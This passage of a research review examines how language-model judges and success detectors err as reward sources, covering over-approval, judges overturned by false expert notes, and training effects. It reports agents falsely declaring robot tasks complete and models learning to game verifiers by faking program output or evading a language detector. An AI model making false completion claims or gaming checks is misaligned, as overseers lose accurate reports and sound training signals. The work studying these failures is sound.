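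Repeated answers also give some evidence on whether the judge was uncertain. The researchers asked it for eight answers per run and used the share of "success" answers as a probability. They used the 605 labelled runs to fit a curve that converted this share into a better-calibrated probability, and to choose a new cut-off. Compared with using a single answer, this reduced false approvals on the remaining runs from 59% to 32%, but it also reduced the TPR from 92% to 77%. J rose from 0.33 to 0.45.

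The judge had therefore approved many failures less consistently than real successes, a difference that a single answer per run couldn't show. It seems to lean towards "success" on doubtful runs, which a stricter cut-off can partly correct. The 32% that remained are more likely to be cases where the judge simply misread the run. The correction needed hundreds of runs with known outcomes and eight calls for each new run, and it doesn't show whether the judge would still lean towards "success" if the question asked about failure.

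### Robot judges lean both ways

*FailBench* contains 1,176 failed and 1,021 successful robot attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or made by editing recordings. The top detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and the open model Gemma 4 31B followed at 0.75.

Accuracy depended heavily on what the recording showed. Gemma 4's balanced accuracy was 0.95 on one set of real-robot tasks and 0.58 on a set of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. No detector exceeded 0.60 on assembly. Each detector had its own prompt, which Navasardyan and colleagues did not vary, so the wording of the question can't account for differences this large within one detector. It might still account for some of the differences between detectors.

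The two detectors that answered "failure" to almost everything, RoboFAC and ViFailback, had both been trained specifically to find robot failures. On one set, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of their test recordings were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well.

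The prompt does not seem to have made ViFailback so negative. With the same prompt, the general-purpose model its developers started from reached a balanced accuracy of 0.675, compared with 0.587 for ViFailback. The training made it worse at this task and may also have caused its negative lean. Judges can evidently lean towards either verdict, so not all success detectors over-approve.

The abstract of *FailBench* nevertheless describes a systematic bias towards success when the evidence is ambiguous. This claim rests mainly on the researchers' reading of Gemma 4's written reasoning. In one case, a toy had stopped at the mouth of a drawer. The model wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?", never answered the question, and scored the attempt a success. In another, some grapes appeared to be in the robot's grip in one camera view, while two other views showed them still on the table.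 The model relied on the first view.

These cases are consistent with a judge that gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, but the evidence is weak. The researchers followed no fixed procedure, read only a small share of the errors and say in an appendix that nothing in this part is statistically supported. Gemma 4 also made outright perceptual errors. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

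Cropping the recording to the relevant area changed some verdicts, even though the question stayed the same. A model looked at four frames and the instruction and drew a box around the area that would show whether the task had succeeded. The detector then judged the recording cropped to that box. When Gemini 3 Flash did both jobs, cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, raising average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. Some of the errors were therefore failures to see the relevant detail, but cropping solves only a small part of the problem.

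Accuracy alone gives little evidence of whether a judge errs toward approval or rejection. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on four sets of robot recordings. Claude 3.7 scored between 42% and 59%, and adding three worked examples raised this to between 56% and 65%. The examples may have taught it what failure looks like or only changed how often it gave each verdict. LLaVA-NeXT scored exactly 50% on two sets and 1% and 7% on the others. Guessing is very unlikely to produce scores of 1% and 7%, so the model may have given nearly the same answer every time, or answers that the researchers' code couldn't read.

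### Agents also approve their own failures

An agent that decides when to stop is judging its own work, and it can approve that work too readily even when nobody asks whether it succeeded. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 30 simulated robot manipulation tasks. Each attempt ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or ran out of time, and a separate scorer used the simulator's records to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

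| Agent | Episodes declared complete | False claims among these | Failed episodes declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) | 94.6% | 26.0% | 82.1% |
| Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 91.8% | 21.8% | 70.9% |

These percentages imply that both agents declared practically every success complete. Treated as verdicts, the claims have a TPR of about 100% and a J of only 0.18 for Claude Code and 0.29 for Codex. The available choices may explain part of this, since an agent that doesn't claim success has to give up or keep working. Claude Code also made 70% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way.

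The failures were often visible in the agents' last images. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the instruction and the last images the agent received before it declared the task complete. When asked to decide between success and failure, GPT-6 Astra detected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 80.9% of Codex's. In a chess task, Codex reported that it had placed the white knight on the captured king's square and that the knight was lying on its side. GPT-6 Astra detected that the knight was near the edge of the board.

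Codex runs on the same model as this judge, so an inability to see the failure can't explain most of Codex's false claims. It may have mattered more that Codex had just done the work, or had a record of its own intentions in its context. The comparison makes the fresh judge look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only 23 tasks on which the judge could recognise success from final images. On six others, such as playing a tune, the last image hardly shows the outcome, and the judge rejected many episodes that had succeeded.

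## How do statements around the question change the verdict?

One false sentence about an earlier review can make a judge reverse many of its correct verdicts, even when the judge has tools for checking the agent's work. Developers can influence a judge this way by accident, because a reward prompt usually contains text besides the question.

In the phone-case task, the question "Why did the agent fail?" takes for granted that the agent failed. This is a presupposition, and any direct answer accepts it. "A reviewer found some requirements unmet. Did the agent succeed?" makes the negative claim in a separate statement, before a neutral question. "The agent reports that this is the cheapest case. Is the agent right?" makes the judge assess the agent's report instead of the cart.

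An outside claim about the run is a borderline case of framing, because a real reviewer's opinion is evidence about the run. The claim is pure framing only if it carries no information, which researchers can arrange by writing it themselves.

### A false note about an earlier review

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the agent's full trajectory and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed about 980 runs from five datasets. Three are parts of AJ-Bench, with tasks on files, Postgres databases and web research. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix reported software bugs. Each dataset's own checks supplied the correct verdicts.

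Each judge assessed a run three times without a note, and the majority answer became its verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a one-sentence note that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the note stated that a domain expert was confident that the agent "left some of the task's requirements UNMET". If the judge had failed the run, the note stated that the expert had found every requirement met.

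| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned, average of five datasets (%) | Range across datasets (%) | Accuracy without notes (%) | Accuracy with a note against every correct verdict (%) | Accuracy with a note against every verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 36–48 | 76.3 | 47.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 12–77 | 72.1 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27 | 6–48 | 70.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 |
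| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 3–27 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate when a note opposed each of its correct verdicts. The results in the last column are better because a note that opposes every verdict is right whenever the judge was wrong. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 lost 78 correct verdicts and gained 81. Its low rate may be partly due to the choice of runs, since Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

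These rates include some ordinary noise, which Brown and colleagues do not subtract. Noise is unlikely to explain a rate of 40%, but it matters more for their weaker note, in which someone who "only skimmed this quickly" thinks the agent might not have finished. This note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps in their investigations (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the two open models did so less often. The correlations don't prove that investigating makes a judge more suggestible, because an unclear run takes longer to check and is also easier to dispute.

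### What makes a note persuasive

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which errors each run contained. A note then attributed all of them to the run. The effect is the share of previously unmarked errors that the judge now marked:

effect = (errors marked with the note − errors marked without it) / (errors on the list − errors marked without it).

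If the judge marks two of seven errors without the note and five with it, the effect is 3/5, or 60%.

| What varied | Effect on the judge (%) |
|---|---|
| Asserting or asking to check | Stating that the run contains the errors: 65; telling the judge to treat it as containing them: 46; asking the judge to check for them: 22 to 24 |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80; reviewer: 69; no source: 62; automated checker: 54; earlier language-model judge: 38 |
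| Certainty | "Definitely": 62; "likely": 41; "appearing to": 35; "possibly": 22 |
| Placement | End of the system prompt (the judge's standing instructions): 77; message after the trajectory: 66; one message inside the trajectory: 43; 25 such messages: 42 |

The largest difference within a single comparison is between stating an error as fact and asking the judge to look for it. Attributing the claim to a source strengthens the effect, but an unattributed claim still reached 62%. Repeating the claim 25 times inside the trajectory worked no better than making it once.

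Some of the newly marked errors may have been real, because all of these runs had failed and nobody had established which errors they contained. A request to check could also lead a careful judge to find errors it had missed, so the 22% to 24% may not all be bias. The ranking comes from one judge, and other models may rank the sources differently.

### Claims of failure and claims of success

On four of the five datasets, a claim of failure broke more correct verdicts than a claim of success.

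| Dataset | Correct passes overturned by a claim of failure (%) | Correct fails overturned by a claim of success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench, Postgres | 61 | 34 |
| AJ-Bench, web research | 53 | 14 |
| AJ-Bench, files | 50 | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 | 36 |

SWE-bench Verified makes up about half of the runs, so pooling the results hides the pattern for some judges. Without it, all four judges were more vulnerable to claims of failure than to claims of success. Brown and colleagues suspect that this benchmark is an exception because the agent had often run tests that passed, which may make a judge less likely to accept a note reporting failure and more likely to accept one reporting success. They also suggest that the models may have seen this widely used benchmark in training. They tested neither explanation.

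Other studies found that judges over-approve, but over-approval does not explain why these judges gave way more easily to claims of failure. Suppose a judge approves whenever the evidence for success passes a threshold, and a claim in either direction shifts the evidence by the same amount. If the threshold is too low, few failures fall far below it, so a claim of success should overturn many of the judge's correct rejections. The results on four datasets show the opposite pattern. Either these judges did not over-approve, which is possible because they had tools, or claims of failure shift the evidence more than claims of success do. The judges' original error rates on successes and on failures would help to settle this, but Brown and colleagues do not report them separately.

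Claims of failure may sway a judge more because they are easier to defend. One missed requirement is enough to fail a run, and a judge can usually find something debatable. In one web-research task, the agent called a museum's erhu (a Chinese fiddle) a "huqin", the name of the wider family of instruments. Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 usually accepted this as a minor inaccuracy, but after a claim of failure, it cited the same fact as grounds for failing the run.

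A developer might hope to correct an over-approving judge by adding a standing claim of failure to the prompt. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.50, so that Youden's J is 0.40. If the claim overturns a share s of its correct approvals and a share h of its wrong ones, then

J = 0.90(1 − s) − 0.50(1 − h).

J improves only if h is more than 1.8 times s. Opus 4.7 changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.7, but those figures combine claims in both directions, so we can't tell from the published results whether the trick would help. Even if J improved, the judge would withhold the reward from many more successful runs.

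### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. The judge reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note in 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus 4.7 (which the paper also calls Opus 4.6) and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. In about 11% of the two judges' reversals, the judge stopped investigating early, and in the remaining 14% to 22% it invented support. The open models' errors were spread more evenly across these three causes.

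In one case of deference, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that all 200 were there with the right values, but failed the run and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In one case of invention, an agent had sorted nine files by size, and the judge verified that all nine were in the right place. It then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real files must be unchanged, even though that folder was the one being assessed.

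A judge that stops checking early can give a bad run a high score. In one run, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built a table of 12 made-up ones. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted the real records and scored it 95.

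The shares for the Claude judges also cover ratings of completeness and quality. Three people labelled 97 reversals of success verdicts alone, without seeing the language models' labels. They attributed 73% to deference, 18% to early stopping and 9% to invention. The language models had labelled 26 of the 97 as invention, while the people labelled only nine that way, so the models' figures probably overstate invention.

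A judge is sometimes right to defer to an expert, depending on how confident it already was and how often the expert is wrong. In the customer-records case, the judge's confidence in success without the note was 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. Suppose the expert is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the judge. The expert's claim that the run failed then multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, which leaves about 5 to 1 in favour of success, so the judge should still pass the run. Reversing the verdict would be justified only if the expert were wrong less than 1% of the time. If the judge had started at 0.7, the same claim would have lowered the probability of success to 11%, and it would have been reasonable to fail the run.

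Some notes also led to more thorough checking. In one task, a website blocked access to a film director's list of favourites, and Sonnet 4.6 assumed that the agent's claim about the list was true. After a note of failure, it found an archived copy and saw that the film was not on the list. About a third of the corrected verdicts came from new checks like this one.

Brown and colleagues tested a simple defence by adding a line warning Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable. The share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. They wrote the line for this kind of note, so it may work less well against others.

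### When the question itself takes a side

Brown and colleagues kept the question neutral, whereas *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) put the suggestion in the question itself. It gave nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters material such as a person's account of a legal problem. For a problem about the courts, the question could be "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" or, in the yes-no format, "This is not a courts question, correct?" These suggestions are weaker than a genuine presupposition, such as the one in "Why did the agent fail?", because a model can reject them by answering "no".

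The multiple-choice results show the effect most clearly because they include a neutral question for comparison. The models' accuracy on that question was between 55% and 62%. It averaged 80% when the question named the right option and 44% when it named a wrong one. Adding a misleading reason to a question that named a wrong option did not lower accuracy further, as it averaged 47%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a misleading reason beside a neutral question does much less harm than naming a wrong option. However, accuracy with the misleading reason averaged 74%, well above accuracy on the neutral question alone, when a misleading reason would be expected to lower it. The templates printed in the paper for this condition name the correct option. If A is correct, the template asks "Is this A based on" and then gives a reason for B. If the multiple-choice questions did the same, they gave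 away the answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that judges can ignore a claim placed beside the question, and the results with expert notes suggest that they often can't.

On yes-no questions, accuracy was 52% to 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most models did better when the correct answer was "yes", which is consistent with a bias towards agreeing. No model answered every version of the questions correctly for any of the 594 cases. This is a strict test because each case had about 63 questions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases.

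Some of the negated questions, such as "Is this not a courts question?", are as ambiguous as "Didn't the agent succeed?", so some of the answers counted as errors may not be mistakes. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. A judge that reasons about a run may be less affected by the suggestion, but Brown and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this.

### Judging a statement or its speaker

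A prompt can also ask about the party that made a claim. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, took 790 questions from TruthfulQA and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They put each answer into two prompts. One presented it as a statement and asked "Is this statement correct?" The other had Speaker 2 give it in a short dialogue and asked "Is speaker 2 correct?"

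In the table, right answers stand for successful runs and wrong answers for failed ones.

| Model | TPR, statement → speaker (%) | FPR, statement → speaker (%) | Youden's J, statement → speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60 → 75 | 20 → 33 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 57 → 75 | 10 → 21 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74 → 84 | 24 → 36 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 → 37 | 20 → 22 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
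| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 → 26 | 17 → 14 | 0.15 → 0.11 |

Rabbani and colleagues report an average change of 9.24%, which is the mean size of the ten accuracy changes in percentage points. Three models accepted more of a speaker's answers, both right and wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted slightly fewer. In those three models, J changed much less than the acceptance rates did, so they told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

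Besides the presence of a speaker, the two prompts also differ in how strict a claim they present. The statement has the form "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]", which claims more than simply giving the answer does. If a speaker is asked what archaeologists spend most of their time doing and replies "digging", the reply is roughly right, but calling "digging" *the* correct answer could be criticized as too simple. GPT-4o mini raised this objection to the statement but accepted the speaker's answer.

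A follow-up by Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), *DialDefer*, adds the change in TPR to the change in FPR, so a positive total means a model accepts more when a speaker makes the claim. For GPT-4o, the total was close to zero overall, but it was −53 points on graduate-level science and +58 on personal disputes from Reddit. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the total averaged 15.9 points in absolute value across five models, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

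The total also varied with the speaker's label. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o mini's total was 28 points for "Speaker 2", about 30 for "User" and 12 for "LLM". The total stayed positive, so the model was only less deferential to the "LLM", although Rabbani and colleagues call this a swing from deference to scepticism. A success detector might likewise be stricter with an "AI agent" than with a "user", but these tests used short factual answers and no trajectories.

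### Cues in an ordinary reward prompt

Few developers would deliberately add a false expert to a reward prompt, but ordinary prompts contain milder versions of the same cues. The table shows which ones these studies tested.

| Part of the prompt | Phone-case example | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier human review | "A reviewer found requirements unmet" | Yes, on success verdicts |
| Label from a cheaper first check | "The automatic check flagged an error" | Only on lists of errors, with one judge |
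| The agent's own report | "I've added the cheapest opaque case" | Partly, on customer-service runs |
| Name for the party judged | "The user" or "the AI agent" | Only on factual answers |
| Rubric of expected errors | "Agents often forget to sort by price" | No |
| The judge's role | "You are a strict expert evaluator" | No |
| Presupposition | "Why did the agent fail?" | No, only weaker suggestions |

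The agent's own report is the hardest of these statements to avoid because it is usually part of the trajectory. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents whose last message sometimes announced a refund or a booking change that the database did not contain. Such false claims ended 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. Five judges scored a sample of 295 runs on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored runs that contained confident completion language 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whatever the real outcome.

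That comparison is between different runs, so something else about the confident runs might have raised their scores. Advani also tried removing the closing message and using other prompts, including ones with a checklist and step-by-step reasoning. No combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC above 0.65, so the closing message can't be the only reason the judges struggled. A direct test would add a false claim of completion to some copies of a failed run and leave the other copies unchanged.

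Rubrics that list expected errors also need a direct test. Brown and colleagues suggest that these rubrics could bias a judge, but they gave their judge the list both with and without the note, so their comparison does not measure the list's effect. A warning that agents often forget to sort by price could help the judge catch a real mistake in the phone-case run, or lead it to report that mistake in a run where the agent did sort. Running the judge with and without the warning on both kinds of run would separate the two effects.

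## What does a wording-dependent verdict do to training?

When a judge's verdict depends on wording, the resulting errors mostly slow the agent's training if they fall evenly on every kind of run. But if the judge tends to mark a particular kind of failure as success, it can teach the agent to fail in that way.

### How much of an improvement reaches the reward

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share x of its runs. The judge approves a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so

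average reward = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x,

where J is Youden's J, or TPR − FPR. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the same line for a related problem, measuring how often a language model shows some behaviour when the judge is imperfect. The FPR is a bonus that the agent earns whatever it does. J is the fraction of any real improvement that shows up in the reward.

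Andrade and colleagues' web judge had a J of 0.26 when given two labels and 0.37 when given three. A 10-point rise in the agent's success rate therefore raises the average reward by only 2.6 points with two labels and 3.7 with three. The best robot detector in *FailBench* had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, its J was 0.54.

A fixed lean toward yes lowers J but can't make it negative. If the judge answers yes on a fraction a of runs regardless of the evidence, J is multiplied by (1 − a). In the earlier example with a = 0.3, this cut J from 0.70 to 0.49. Better behaviour still earned more reward on average, but by a smaller margin.

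A smaller margin takes more runs to detect. Suppose one way of shopping succeeds 42% of the time and another 52%. A reward of 0 or 1 with average q has variance q(1 − q). For the difference between the two average rewards to be twice its standard error, the agent must try each behaviour about

n = 4 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

times.

| Judge | J | Average rewards | Runs of each behaviour |
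|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.420 and 0.520 | 200 |
| Three labels | 0.37 | 0.685 and 0.722 | 1,200 |
| Two labels | 0.26 | 0.749 and 0.775 | 2,100 |

Adding "partial success" to the list of labels would save more than 40% of the runs in this example. The calculation relies on the unsafe assumptions that the judge's errors are independent from run to run and equally common for both behaviours.

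### Eight attempts at one task

Many training systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes each attempt's advantage with the group formula introduced earlier. Subtracting the group's mean removes any bonus that every attempt receives. A high FPR still harms training, because failed attempts that the judge approves get the same maximum reward of 1 as successful ones. If the judge approves every attempt, there are no differences to learn from.

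Take eight attempts at the phone-case task, of which two truly succeed. With two labels, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.64, so it approves all eight with probability

0.90² × 0.64⁶ = 5.6%.

Every advantage is then zero, so the agent learns nothing from the eight runs. With three labels, the false positive rate is 0.53 and the probability falls to 1.8%.

Usually the judge approves some of the failures and rejects others. The table shows a typical group under each judge.

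| Judge | Runs approved | Advantage of each approved run | Advantage of each rejected run | Positive credit going to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 successes | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0% |
| Three labels | 2 successes, 3 failures | +0.77 | −1.29 | 60% |
| Two labels | 2 successes, 4 failures | +0.58 | −1.73 | 67% |

Training still moves in the right direction here. With two labels, the four failures the detector approved gain 0.58 each, but the two it rejected lose 1.73 each, so failures lose on average while successes gain.

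If all eight attempts fail, a perfect judge gives each of them 0, and the group has no effect. If the judge wrongly approves one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the approved failure has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. That 2.65 is more than a real success got from the perfect judge in the table.

Even a fairly strict judge produces such groups. With an FPR of 5%, it approves exactly one of eight failures 28% of the time. The web judge's FPRs are much higher, so it rarely approves only one, but it approves some failures and rejects others in 97% of all-failure groups with two labels and 99% with three. All the positive credit again goes to failures. The three-label question wastes fewer groups that contain a success, but it does not help when every attempt has failed.

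Approving failures has a lasting effect if the judge keeps approving the same kind, because the training updates add up. If it picks failures at random, it will reject similar ones in other groups, and the updates tend to cancel out.

### Random errors mostly cost time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the agent gives either a good answer or a bad one. If p is the probability of a bad answer, then

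rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. When J is above zero, bad answers die out. When J is zero, training has no direction, and when J is negative, bad answers take over.

With a J of 0.5, the agent needs roughly twice as many training steps as with a perfect judge. For an agent that succeeds 47% of the time, the web judge's J/σ implies progress 2.5 times slower than with a perfect judge for three labels and 3.3 times slower for two. The number of runs needed to make the direction of learning reliable, shown in the earlier table, grew by larger factors of about six and eleven because it depends on the square of J/σ.

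Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, in groups of eight attempts. They flipped the correct reward at random with fixed probabilities. The model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems before training. The table shows its results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved (%) |
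|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The sign of J mattered as predicted. A J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. A success detector's J could fall below zero if the detector read "fail" as "succeed", or if the code failed to invert the answer to "did the agent fail?" The models with noisy rewards were still behind when training stopped, so only the theory supports the claim that they would eventually catch up.

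Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues attribute this to how fast the last errors disappear late in training, but under their late-training formula that judge should do better. The theory explains the result better early in training, when few answers are right. At a success rate of 12.8%, false positives make the rewards vary much more than false negatives do, so J/σ is 0.68 for the judge with false positives and 1.56 for the other. At a success rate of 47%, the two values would be almost equal (0.82 and 0.86). Random false approvals are therefore especially harmful to an agent that rarely succeeds.

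Researchers had noticed this asymmetry before yes-no judges became a common source of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and flipped some of its rewards at random. The arm learned even when most of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as the false-positive rate rose. An untrained arm rarely reaches its target. If one position in a hundred were close enough to count, a false-positive rate of 10% would produce about ten false rewards for every true one.

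Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that false positives also did more harm in games and simulated navigation tasks. They based the reward on a vision-language model's measure of similarity between the agent's behaviour and an instruction. In one game, the agent earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Agents with this reward scored 41% to 49% below an agent that had only a bonus for exploring. The similarity also stayed high when the researchers put "do not" in front of the instruction, so this kind of reward had trouble with negation too. Unlike random flips, however, these false rewards recurred in the same places.

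### Errors that follow the agent's behaviour

The formula FPR + J × x uses one FPR for everything the agent does, but a real judge may have a much higher FPR for some behaviours than for others. Suppose the phone-case agent has two ways of shopping, with these made-up figures.

| Behaviour | True success rate | Successes approved | Failures approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by price | 60% | 90% | 20% | 0.62 |
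| Click the first result | 10% | 90% | 80% | 0.81 |

The judge catches most failures after sorting, perhaps because the page then shows the prices side by side. After the first-result shortcut, it has no price list to check and approves most failures. If the agent uses each method half the time, the judge's overall TPR is 0.90, its overall FPR is 0.62 and J is 0.28, about the same as the web judge's with two labels. But clicking the first result earns more reward, so training would push the agent towards it. The true success rate would then fall from 35% towards 10%, even though J would never become negative.

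Rad and colleagues' model rules this out by giving every wrong answer the same chance of approval. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens without that restriction. They call an error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer. The rate of systematic errors can change during training, because the model can learn to produce more or fewer of the answers that trigger them.

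The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a perfect verifier raised the share of right answers from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps. They then built specific faults into the verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting marker | Delay |
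| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are numerically close | Plateau below full performance |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau below full performance |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost no right answers |

In the delayed cases, the model eventually came close to what it achieved with the perfect verifier. This was true even with the ban on English, when almost every right answer went unrewarded at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. With false negatives of this kind, a model can still earn the reward by doing the task properly and avoiding the trigger. If a verifier rejected every answer to some type of question, the model could never earn the reward for that type and so could not learn it at all.

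False positives had a different effect because the model could earn the reward without doing the task. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then got a reward of 1, and learning stalled.

The word "python" did more damage than "Certainly" because a model that learned to mention Python wrote a short program, did not run it, and made up the output, whereas a model that learned to open with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic. Right answers in this experiment earned a reward with or without the word, so the TPR was 1 and J could not fall below zero. The model still collapsed, for the same reason that the phone-case agent would abandon sorting. A fake program always earned a reward, while an honest attempt at the sum earned one only when the answer was right, which was about one time in five at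 the start.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference as the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to answers that contain a trigger, which they call the conditional advantage. A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one faded during training and did little harm.

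The verifier's initial error rate predicted the training outcome poorly. When the researchers had the verifier accept close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided error apparently pushed the model to keep overestimating or underestimating. A developer who compared two judges by J before training could therefore choose the more harmful one.

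Changes of verdict on borderline runs are systematic in this sense. A judge's lean towards yes or no has the most effect when the evidence is nearly balanced, and the agent's actions partly determine whether it is. If the agent never opens the price list, the screenshots leave the outcome unclear, and a judge that leans towards yes will often approve the run. The agent can therefore learn not to open the price list. It can learn this even if the judge's answer on each unclear run is partly random, because unclear runs as a group still get more reward than they deserve.

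In the experiments on sums, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Skipping the price list could have a similar effect, since it is common among untrained agents and probably correlates with failure. But a judge's bias is much weaker than a rule that accepts every answer containing a word. A biased judge might approve an unclear run 62% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Whether that is enough to teach the agent to skip the price list depends on how much better the careful behaviour does.

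### Faulty tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, provides evidence in the other direction. The study used naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. A later project added about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the reward and another set with the extra tests, using the same 250 tasks and random seeds. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points, before collecting the data.

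After 400 steps, the models trained on the weak tests were only 0.20 points behind on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Both sets of models had improved. Two other model families also stayed within the 1.5-point limit. But the weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the progress.

In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one approval, depending on the model, every approved program failed the extra tests, so failures received all the credit. Yet the share of false approvals did not grow during training, even when Zhang continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and training apparently did not make them specialise in it. Zhang also examined all 2,821 false approvals for the main model and found that only about 48% were definitely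 wrong programs. Many of the others failed because of problems in the extra tests.

Zhang's results may differ from Egashira and colleagues' partly because the weak tests offered no general shortcut. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum. A success detector's lean seems closer to the "python" shortcut, since an agent could win approval on many shopping tasks by leaving the evidence unclear. The weak tests were also more accurate than the web judge. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed them failed the extra tests, while 45% of the web judge's approvals would be failures with two labels and an agent that succeeds 47% of the time. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find shortcuts that these missed.

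The calculations for groups of eight also assumed that the judge errs independently on each attempt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, checked this for rule-based verifiers of mathematics. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced 24,998 groups of eight answers, and the correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. The standard formula for clustered data turns that into an effective number of independent answers:

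8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7.

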